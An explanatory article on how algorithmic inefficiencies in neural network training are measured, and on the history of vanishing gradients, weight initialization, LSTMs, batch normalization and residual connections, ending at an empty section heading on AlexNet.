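# Algorithmic inefficiencies in neural networks and the chance of a sudden efficiency breakthrough

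## What is an algorithmic inefficiency, and how is its cost measured?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set from examples during training. Training and using a network both take compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. An algorithmic inefficiency is a feature of the method, rather than the chips or the budget, that makes a result take more compute than it would with a known or later method. Some inefficiencies increase the compute required by a few percent, while others have increased it by a factor of ten or more, or have kept a network from learning at all.

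Such flaws are hard to notice because a badly trained network usually still works to some degree, and nothing shows that a better result was possible. Measuring a flaw therefore requires comparing two methods, and most of the difficulty is in making the comparison fair.

### How a network learns, and what that costs

The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

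Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The program runs a batch of examples forward through the layers and computes the loss. It then works backward from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Corrections therefore reach the early layers only through all the later ones. The program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, and repeats the process with new examples.

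Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for training compute. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, needs only the forward pass, or about 200 billion FLOP per token for the same model. That is a tiny fraction of the training compute, but it recurs with every token that users request.

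### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that when neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, the loss of their language models was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. On logarithmic axes, this relation is a straight line sloping gently down.

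The same conversion can turn a difference in loss into a difference in compute. Because the line is so shallow, lowering the loss by 1% at equal compute has the same effect as using 22% more compute, and lowering it by 5% has the same effect as using 2.8 times as much. Small errors in measuring loss therefore cause large errors in estimates of efficiency.

The formula now in wider use, as given by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a bigger model leaves less of a fixed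 compute budget for data, and one split between the two gives the lowest loss.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the same kind of regularity for images as well as text, over many orders of magnitude, and treats its cause as unsettled. A popular suggestion is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws already in the data, such as those in word frequencies. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that a scaling law may summarize behavior without fully explaining what causes it. Extending the line far beyond the measured range therefore relies on the unproven assumption that the pattern continues.

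### Where the waste occurs

Inefficiencies fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Does it show when one compares loss at equal FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost learning signal | The gradient fades, blows up or never reaches some of the weights | Yes, as a higher loss or as no learning at all |
| Badly divided resources | The total budget is adequate, but the split between model size and data is poor | Yes, as a higher loss |
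| Faulty software or number format | A bug, or a format with too few or needlessly many digits, corrupts or slows the calculation | In part: damage to the loss shows, lost speed does not |
| Idle hardware | Chips wait for memory or for other chips | No, only in time and money |

The last column matters because most published measurements count FLOP. FlashAttention, a way of organizing one step of a language model so that the chip moves less data to and from memory, does not change the FLOP count. Yet it apparently made some training setups three times faster, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs). The essay also points out that such gains are limited, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. A developer whose chips do useful work 40% of the time can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better utilization.

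The dollar cost of training a model can fall much faster than the FLOP needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy had fallen tenfold in about four years. In a public contest with the same target, entrants cut the dollar cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The drop in dollar cost reflects cheaper cloud services, newer chips and better use of those chips, as well as any change in the algorithm.

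### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements are measured in units that can't be compared directly, such as accuracy on one test and loss on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method's result. To find it, one trains a model with each method using the same compute C, then estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to do as well as the new one. The gain is C′/C. Each run has to make the best use of its compute, or the ratio will reflect careless setup as well as the difference in method.

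Suppose the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the same amount as the 100-billion-weight model above. The gain is 10²⁵ / (2 × 10²⁴) = 5. A developer can then reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute, or keep using 10²⁵ FLOP and match what the old method would achieve with 5 × 10²⁵, if the gain stays the same at that size.

That larger figure is the effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed reference method. Hernandez and Brown estimated its growth between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold, and the algorithms they measured had become 25 times more efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of their paper speculative, since the 25-fold gain came from image classification and the largest experiments of 2018 were on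 other tasks.

A single number of this kind depends on several choices, including which test is used. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of tuning a model on human examples and preferences, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and nothing on many others.

The choice of baseline, the older method in the comparison, can change the result almost as much. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set the standard in 2012. At first, many of them reached the target after exactly 31 passes through the data, when the standard recipe cut the learning rate tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. AlexNet was also easy to beat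 in one respect, because it had come within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its makers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain from 2012 to 2019 would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Effective compute is also a poor measure of gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called its teacher. A newsletter essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Someone has to train the teacher first, and distillation does not produce a better model when given as much compute as the teacher used, so it would be misleading to count this as a more than thirtyfold gain.

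Whether better training text counts as an algorithmic gain depends partly on the definition. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, distinguish between changes to the model recipe since 2019 and the move from a collection of about 9 billion tokens to far larger and more carefully filtered ones. Here, choosing and filtering text counts as part of the method, because it belongs to neither the chips nor the budget.

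### When the gain depends on scale

The gain of 5 in the worked example holds at every level of compute only if the two methods' scaling lines are parallel. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain, which is the horizontal distance between the lines, grows with compute.

Made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Let the reducible part of the loss (the loss minus E) fall as 1/C^0.08 under the old method and as 1/C^0.09 under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute shows that the gain grows as the old method's compute to the power 1/9. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 1.3. If the gain is 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, the rest follows:

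| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.85 |
| 10²⁰ | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |

A laboratory that tried the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP would save 10% of the compute and might dismiss the saving as noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the method would use more compute than the old one, and the laboratory would drop it. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same method would cut the compute needed by a factor of four.

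*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM, the dominant design before 2017, reads text one token after another. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The study trained small language models of each type over a range of sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 times more efficient at a remaining loss of 2.5. Because the gain changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, and a single multiplier as the value of that function at one stated scale. None of the models had more than 29 million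 weights, so any figure for large models is an extrapolation.

It is not always clear which changes belong in this class. Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant gain of 2, a figure taken from earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so they disagree widely about its size.

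### How one flaw hides another

Suppose a network has thirty layers, and the gradient dies out before it reaches the first twenty. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which long held back deep networks. The first twenty layers keep their random starting weights and scramble the input before it reaches the last ten. Adding ten more layers scrambles the input further, and cleaning the data gives the last ten layers only slightly better examples of scrambled input. A researcher who tries both changes will see them fail and may conclude that depth and data don't help, which is true of this network but not in general. Both changes begin to help once the gradient reaches the early layers.

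ShuffleNet, a 2017 image classifier with unusually sparse connections, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 21 times less compute. But when Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range, they could not get the network to learn at all. Without that step, the sparse design would have looked worthless. The compute-equivalent gain has no finite value in such a case, because no amount of extra compute brings the version without the step to the target.

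This dependence also makes it misleading to multiply individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements between their LSTM and a modern transformer one at a time. The product of those gains was 21.7, but the measured gain from all the improvements together was 7.9. They suspect that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts rely on it.

### Mistakes and inventions

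Some efficiency gains correct a mistake, where people had been using the wrong value for a setting and could have chosen a better one under the existing method. Others come from an invention, such as the transformer, that nobody could have reached by adjusting the settings of an LSTM. The clearest correction in language models came in 2022, when Chinchilla scaling replaced the balance of model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended with one that used far more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the largest scales of the time.

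Even that case is less clear than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error lasted for years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs. A choice that is nearly harmless at small scale but wasteful at large scale becomes a mistake only as training budgets grow.

A new component can also help partly by making up for a badly chosen setting. Hernandez and Brown suspected that ShuffleNet would have trained without batch normalization if they had chosen its starting weights carefully enough.

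A new method can also seem more efficient than it is if the older method it is compared with was badly tuned. Researchers long held that plain gradient descent was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold advantage for a version of Adam, but they cite later work that found only a very small gap once plain gradient descent had the right settings. They acknowledge that similar undiscovered "golden" settings might exist for the LSTM, in which case some of the transformer's measured advantage would be due to poor tuning of the LSTM.

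## Why did deep networks fail to train before about 2010?

A deep network has many layers between its input and its output. Researchers expected deep networks to learn complicated tasks better than shallow ones, because each layer could build on features from the layer below. But before 2006, researchers rarely managed to train one. The main exception was convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

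Deep networks failed to train mostly because signals shrank as they passed through the layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a factor, in both the forward and backward passes, and the usual settings made most of these factors smaller than one.

### One factor per layer

In a chain with a single unit in each layer, each unit multiplies its input by a weight w and passes the result, s, through a nonlinear function f. The classic choice for f was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the unit's input changes slightly, its output changes by w × f′(s) times as much, where f′(s) is the slope of the curve at s.

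In a chain of ten units, backpropagation computes the gradient at the bottom by multiplying the gradient at the top by ten factors of the form w × f′(s), where w is a weight and f′(s) is the slope of the sigmoid. That slope equals f × (1 − f), which is never more than 1/4, so the ten slopes multiply to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. With weights of about 1, the bottom of the chain receives at most about a millionth of the correction that arrives at the top.

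A weight above 4 could make up for a slope of 1/4, but a large weight also pushes s away from zero, toward the ends of the curve, where the sigmoid is almost flat and the unit is called saturated. For a unit whose only input is 1, the factor peaks at about 0.22, with a weight of about 1.5. It falls to 0.07 with a weight of 4 and to 0.0005 with a weight of 10.

Raising the learning rate doesn't help either. It multiplies every layer's steps by the same factor, so the early layers remain as far behind as before.

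Real layers have many units, and the correction travels back along every path through them. Each path contributes a product of factors, and the gradient is the sum of these products. Some products are positive and others negative, so they can cancel, and a wider network does not reliably restore the gradient.

When the factors are larger than one, the gradient explodes instead. Both problems are most severe in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their previous state back in at each step. Over a sequence of 100 steps, a recurrent network acts like a network of 100 layers that share the same weights. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves 0.00003 of the gradient after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. Explosions are easier to treat. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposed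 shrinking the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit. No such simple rule restores a vanished gradient, because the information about which way to move the early weights is almost gone.

### The right size for random starting weights

The weights need random starting values because units that start out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. A short calculation shows how large those values should be.

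Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight with mean zero and variance v. The variance of the sum is n × v times the average squared input. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's variance by n × v, and its typical size by the square root of that. To keep the signal the same size, n × v should be about 1. This assumes that the nonlinear function has a slope of about 1 near zero, which is true of the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, but not of the sigmoid.

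Rectified units pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. On average this removes half of the squared signal, so n × v has to be about 2 to compensate.

With 100 inputs per unit and a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance is 0.0001 and n × v is 0.01. The signal shrinks tenfold at each layer, or by a factor of 10¹⁰ over ten layers. A standard deviation of 0.1 would have preserved it.

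| Standard deviation of the weights (100 inputs per unit) | Signal left after ten layers, slope of 1 | Signal left after ten layers, rectified units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.058 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.14 | about 32 | 1 |
| 0.2 | about 1,000 | 32 |

Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a 2015 interview (transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*) that gradient descent can only strengthen an existing relationship between input and output. If the signal fades out before it reaches the last layer, the output doesn't depend on the input, so training has no relationship to strengthen.

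The same calculation applies to the backward pass, except that n is the number of units in the next layer. For layers of unequal width, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise that sets the variance to 2 divided by the sum of the two widths. They also showed that the common practice at the time, drawing each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, makes n × v equal to 1/3. For 100 inputs, this gives the 0.058 in the table.

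### Diagnosis in recurrent networks, and the LSTM

Hochreiter (1991) diagnosed the problem almost two decades before that formula. His German student thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, analyzed how errors fade as they travel back through a recurrent network. His later English account, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, gives the argument about the sigmoid's slope and explains why larger weights fail.

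Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reduced the problem to a single tanh unit connected to itself. The unit received a signal during the first three steps of a sequence and had to preserve one bit, the sign of its output, until the end despite random noise in its input. The unit can do this if its weight on itself is above 1, because it then has two stable states. Gradient descent often failed to find this solution even for sequences of 20 steps, especially when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. It almost never succeeded with much longer sequences.

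Bengio and his co-authors also proved that badly chosen weights are not the only cause of the difficulty. A network that stores information in stable states cannot be both robust to noise and easy to train. To hold a bit despite noise, it has to pull slightly disturbed states back toward the same stable state. A small change in an early input then makes almost no difference later on, which means the gradient vanishes.

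Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, solved this with a new design, the LSTM. They found that keeping the factor w × f′(s) at exactly 1 requires f to be a straight line and the unit's weight on itself to be 1. The unit then keeps its value from one step to the next, and errors travel back through it without shrinking or growing.

Such a unit works poorly on its own because its incoming weight receives contradictory corrections, since the same weight has to store some inputs and ignore others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, small units that learn when to let a value into the memory and when to let it out.

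In one of their tests, a network had to store the first symbol of a sequence and reproduce it at the end. Hochreiter's English account lists the results for the LSTM and three older methods. Real-time recurrent learning and backpropagation through time both compute the ordinary gradient. The sequence chunker is a stack of recurrent networks in which higher levels receive only the inputs that lower levels failed to predict.

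| Method | Steps to remember across | Successful trials | Training until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | none by 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | none by 5,000,000 |
| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

On a harder version with no regular pattern between the first symbols and the last, the LSTM needed 30,000 training sequences for a gap of 50 steps and 49,000 for a gap of 1,000. A gap twenty times as long needed only about 1.6 times as many sequences.

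These tasks were artificial, and success on them can mean little. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that they could solve several benchmarks from rival papers faster by guessing all the weights at random until a network worked. They concluded that those benchmarks were too easy and guessing would be hopeless on realistic tasks.

### Training one layer at a time

The LSTM helped recurrent networks retain information over many time steps, but it didn't help train ordinary networks with many layers, where each layer has its own weights. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) reported the first widely noticed success in training these networks.

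Their method avoided sending a gradient through the whole untrained stack. It first trained the lowest layer, without labels, to model the data. It then fixed that layer and trained the next one on its output, and so on upward. Only after this pretraining did a slower procedure adjust all the layers together. (Today's language models also go through a stage called pretraining, but it trains all the layers at once.)

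The network in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* modeled images of handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.7 million connections. It misclassified 1.25% of the test digits, according to a summary of the paper. Hinton (2005) had said that he started with an algorithm that struggled to learn more than a few thousand weights.

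Pretraining provided starting weights that already carried information about the input when training of the whole network began. A signal could pass through the layers and produce a useful gradient. Researchers took some years to establish how much of the benefit came from this better signal flow and how much from anything learned without labels.

### Better starting weights and rectified units

Glorot and Bengio investigated why ordinary networks trained poorly without pretraining. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each and recorded the signals and gradients in every layer. One task was to name the shapes in small computer-generated images of one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. They could generate as many of these images as they liked, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure on this task.

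With sigmoid units, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon fell to near 0 and got stuck there. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the randomly weighted lower layers produce nothing useful at first, so training pushes the last hidden layer's output toward 0 to keep it from affecting the answer. A tanh unit's slope is greatest at an output of 0, but a sigmoid unit's curve is flat there, which cuts off the correction needed for the layers below to learn. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did.

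They then compared the usual starting weights with their own. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each network got wrong.

| Units and starting weights | Shapes | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Small ImageNet (gray photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
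| Tanh, new weights | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |

On the shapes task, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing among nine possible answers, while changing the activation function and the range of the random initial weights brought the error below 16%. On the other three datasets, the same changes reduced the error by a few percentage points at most. Five layers were still few enough for a network to train tolerably well with the usual initial weights.

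Rectified units change the other part of the factor, the slope. The slope is exactly 1 when a unit is active, so ten active units in a row contribute 1¹⁰, or 1, instead of a millionth. But an inactive unit has a slope of 0 and passes back no correction for that example. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 2010 that rectified units improved networks that recognize objects and compare faces, though they still used pretraining. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that deep rectified networks could reach their best performance without pretraining when they had large labeled datasets. AlexNet also used rectified units.

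Rectified units need larger starting weights, and in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft derived the condition that n × v should be 2. Under the older condition of 1, the signal's variance halves at every layer. In a 22-layer network, this shrinks the signal's size by a factor of about 2,000, and training still worked but started more slowly. In a 30-layer network, the factor is about 33,000, and training stalled completely with the older weights but succeeded with the new ones.

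### Momentum, and how much the starting scale mattered

Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) tested the starting weights more cleanly in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*. They trained networks of 7 to 11 layers, made of ordinary sigmoid units, to reproduce images after squeezing them through a narrow middle layer. Each unit took input from only 15 units in the layer below, so the size of its summed input did not depend on that layer's width.

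Then they multiplied all the starting weights by a constant and repeated the training. On a task with images of curves, the training error was 0.074 at the normal scale. Larger weights slowed the training, and the error rose to 0.083 at twice the normal scale and 0.35 at four times. At half the normal scale, the error was 16, more than 200 times as high as at the normal scale, and the network had learned nothing useful.

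The condition on n × v helps explain the cliff. For a sigmoid, the factor per layer also includes the square of the slope, which is at most 1/4, so the factor is at most 15 × 1 × (1/4)², or 0.94. This is just about enough to preserve a signal. Halving the weights reduces the factor to 0.23, and most of the signal is gone after a few layers.

Their other change was to momentum, a long-known addition to gradient descent. With momentum, the program moves each weight by a running velocity rather than by the current gradient alone. At each step it keeps a fixed share of the old velocity and adds the new correction. If the share is 0.99 and the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to a hundred times their original length, while corrections that alternate in direction cancel out.

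With good starting weights, the best momentum setting cut the error of plain gradient descent from 0.48 to 0.074 on the curves task and from 36.4 to 7.7 on images of faces. A far more complicated method that uses the curvature of the loss did only slightly better, at 0.058 and 7.5. Networks with badly scaled starting weights still trained poorly with momentum, though, so poor starting weights had helped to hide how useful momentum was.

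Sutskever and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks, without LSTM memory units. On a task that required adding two numbers from a sequence of about 80 steps, the network gave a wrong answer in 39% of cases without momentum and in 0.025% of cases with it. The starting weights set the main factor by which signals were multiplied at each step to 1.1, slightly above the point at which signals fade. Many researchers had thought such tasks were almost impossible to learn with this kind of training. Sutskever's doctoral thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributes part of the earlier failure to flawed random starting weights.

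### Batch normalization and residual connections

Good starting weights keep the signal at a suitable size at first, but once training changes the weights, the signal can become too large or too small. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, corrects this throughout training. For each unit, the program computes the mean and standard deviation of the signal over the current batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns. If all the weights feeding a unit double, the division cancels the change.

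Ioffe and Szegedy tested this on Inception, then a leading image classifier. With batch normalization and a higher learning rate, the network matched its original accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. This is close to a compute-equivalent gain of 14, though each step takes slightly more compute and they also changed several other settings. At the original learning rate, the network with batch normalization needed slightly less than half as many steps as the original. Most of the benefit therefore came from the higher learning rate that the steadier signal allowed.

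They also replaced Inception's rectified units with sigmoids. This version classified almost 70% of images correctly with batch normalization, but never did better than chance without it. The sigmoid's bad reputation was therefore partly due to how the rest of the network was set up.

With these repairs, researchers could train networks of twenty or thirty layers, but they then met a different problem. Late in 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on small photographs. The deeper network had a higher error on both the test images and the images it was trained on. The higher training error meant that the cause was not overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged,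 but gradient descent did not find that solution.

The remedy in residual networks was to pass the input through by default. Each block of layers computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input x, so the output is x + F(x). If the block has nothing to contribute, F only has to be zero. The slope of the block is 1 + F′(x) instead of F′(x) alone. The product of many such slopes, when expanded, always includes a term equal to 1, so some of the gradient reaches the bottom undiminished. The LSTM's memory unit had already used the same principle across time.

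On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a plain network had an error of 27.9% with 18 layers and 28.5% with 34. With residual connections, the error was 27.9% with 18 layers and 25.0% with 34. The connections made almost no difference to final accuracy at 18 layers, so a test at that depth alone would have missed most of their value. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained networks of 152 layers.

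Vanishing gradients probably did not hold back the plain 34-layer network. It had batch normalization, and He and colleagues checked that its gradients were a healthy size. They suspected that it was learning extremely slowly for some other reason, which they did not identify. Residual connections nevertheless became standard, and the transformer uses them around each of its layers.

### Why so cheap a repair took so long

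Changing the range of the random starting weights takes one line of code and no extra compute. A widely read 1998 guide by Yann LeCun and colleagues had already recommended the correct rule, a standard deviation of 1/√n, which makes n × v equal to 1. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio still described the smaller range as the common choice.

The rule went unquestioned partly because its error did little harm in the shallow networks most people used. With n × v at 1/3, the signal shrinks threefold over two layers, which training can easily make up for. Over five layers it shrinks about sixteenfold, and over ten layers more than 240-fold. But when people tried deep networks and saw them fail, there already seemed to be a good explanation.

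That explanation was the shape of the loss. A deep network's loss may have more than one low point, and theory gave no reason to expect gradient descent to find a good one. It might end in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Sutskever recalled in the 2015 interview that people widely believed networks with ten hidden layers could not be trained, and that experience seemed to confirm it. A network whose gradient has vanished also stops improving, so from the loss alone it looks the same as one stuck in a local minimum. Even Glorot and Bengio wrote that the badly initialized networks were apparently heading for poorer local minima.

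Momentum had a similar history. Researchers studied it extensively in the 1990s, but Sutskever and colleagues point out that the theory dealt with the last phase of training, when a network is close to a solution and noise from using small batches of training data dominates. Momentum gives no lasting advantage in that phase, and some experts advised against it. But deep networks spend most of their training far from a solution, where momentum helps a great deal.

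The success of pretraining in 2006 then suggested that deep networks needed it. Some evidence supported this view, since pretraining helped even with an unlimited supply of training examples. But Glorot and Bengio found that better starting weights removed a good part of the gap between networks with and without pretraining, and rectified units closed it on large labeled datasets. In speech recognition, researchers first credited pretraining for the success of deep networks, then found that random starting weights did equally well with enough labeled recordings. Learning from unlabeled data could still help where labels were scarce. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning* (2020), describes two moves from pretraining to purely supervised learning, one between 1991 and 1995 and the other between 2006 and 2011. The sequence chunker, which the LSTM outperformed, belongs to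 the earlier move.

Pretraining was an improvement, but it also delayed the diagnosis, because it worked around the badly scaled weights without revealing them. Sutskever said in 2015 that finding the right scale many years earlier would not have made neural networks useful by itself. He listed more data and more computation among the things that had changed since then.

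## Would those fixes have been enough on the computers of the 1990s?

Later methods would have helped a good deal with small tasks such as reading digits, even on the computers of the time. They would not have been enough for recognizing ordinary photographs, the task on which neural networks' success in 2012 convinced much of the field. One training run would have taken about 150 years on a fast 1995 processor, and nobody had a large enough collection of labeled photographs.

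Geoffrey Hinton later gave four reasons for the earlier failures, which Gao's lecture slides, *A brief history of deep learning*, reproduce. The labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong nonlinear function. In another lecture, Hinton gave smaller figures, saying computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. In both versions, better methods could have fixed the weights and the nonlinear function with almost no extra resources, but could not have supplied the missing data and computing power.

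### Plain networks on a graphics chip

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested how well an old method would work with nothing added but speed. They trained plain networks with two to nine hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They used no pretraining, convolutional layers or momentum. Before each pass through the data they rotated, stretched and warped the images slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. A graphics chip, built to do many simple calculations at once for video games, ran the training 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

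Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits after 114.5 hours of training. Without the graphics chip, that training would have taken about six months. The previous record was 39 errors, from a convolutional network with pretraining. A difference of four images could be luck, but the plain network had at least matched much more elaborate methods. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) then lowered the error rate from 0.35% to 0.31% by combining several such networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

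Cireşan and colleagues called backpropagation an "ancient algorithm" and concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. But their experiment doesn't show that speed can make up for badly scaled starting weights, because their weights were already well scaled, which is one of the repairs on Hinton's list. They drew each weight uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.00083. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, n × v is then 0.83. Their version of the tanh curve has a slope of 1.14 at zero, which raises the factor per layer to about 1.09. A signal could therefore pass through nine hidden layers of 1,000 units without fading, and their network of that shape reached an error of 0.44%.

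### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read digits from handwritten zip codes. It had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds. The original images were apparently lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original misread 102.

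Karpathy then added modern methods one after another without enlarging the network. One was dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, making it harder for the network to memorize its examples.

| Version of the 1989 network | Test digits misread (of 2,007) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt as in 1989 | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| And a version of Adam in place of plain gradient descent | 72 | 3.59% |
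| And images shifted by up to one pixel, with longer training | 43 | 2.19% |
| And dropout and rectified units, with longer training | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors. Training with them on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, so a researcher who knew of them could have used them at the time.

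Yet the two methodological flaws on Hinton's list had little to do with the improvement. Karpathy found that rectified units brought no substantial gain by themselves. The 1989 starting weights also seem to have been large enough already, although he had to guess the formula because of a probable misprint. Most of the gain came from shifted images and dropout, which both reduce overfitting. The network could already learn its training images, but it had too few of them. With only the modern loss function added, it made no errors on those images but slightly more errors than before on the test images.

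More data would also have required more computing. When Karpathy used the old methods on 50,000 images, his network went through them 100 times, so it processed about 30 times as many examples as LeCun's had. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, that training would have taken three months.

Karpathy thought residual connections and batch normalization would have been of little use in 1989 because they mainly help much larger networks. He concluded that further progress would have required a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

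### What AlexNet needed

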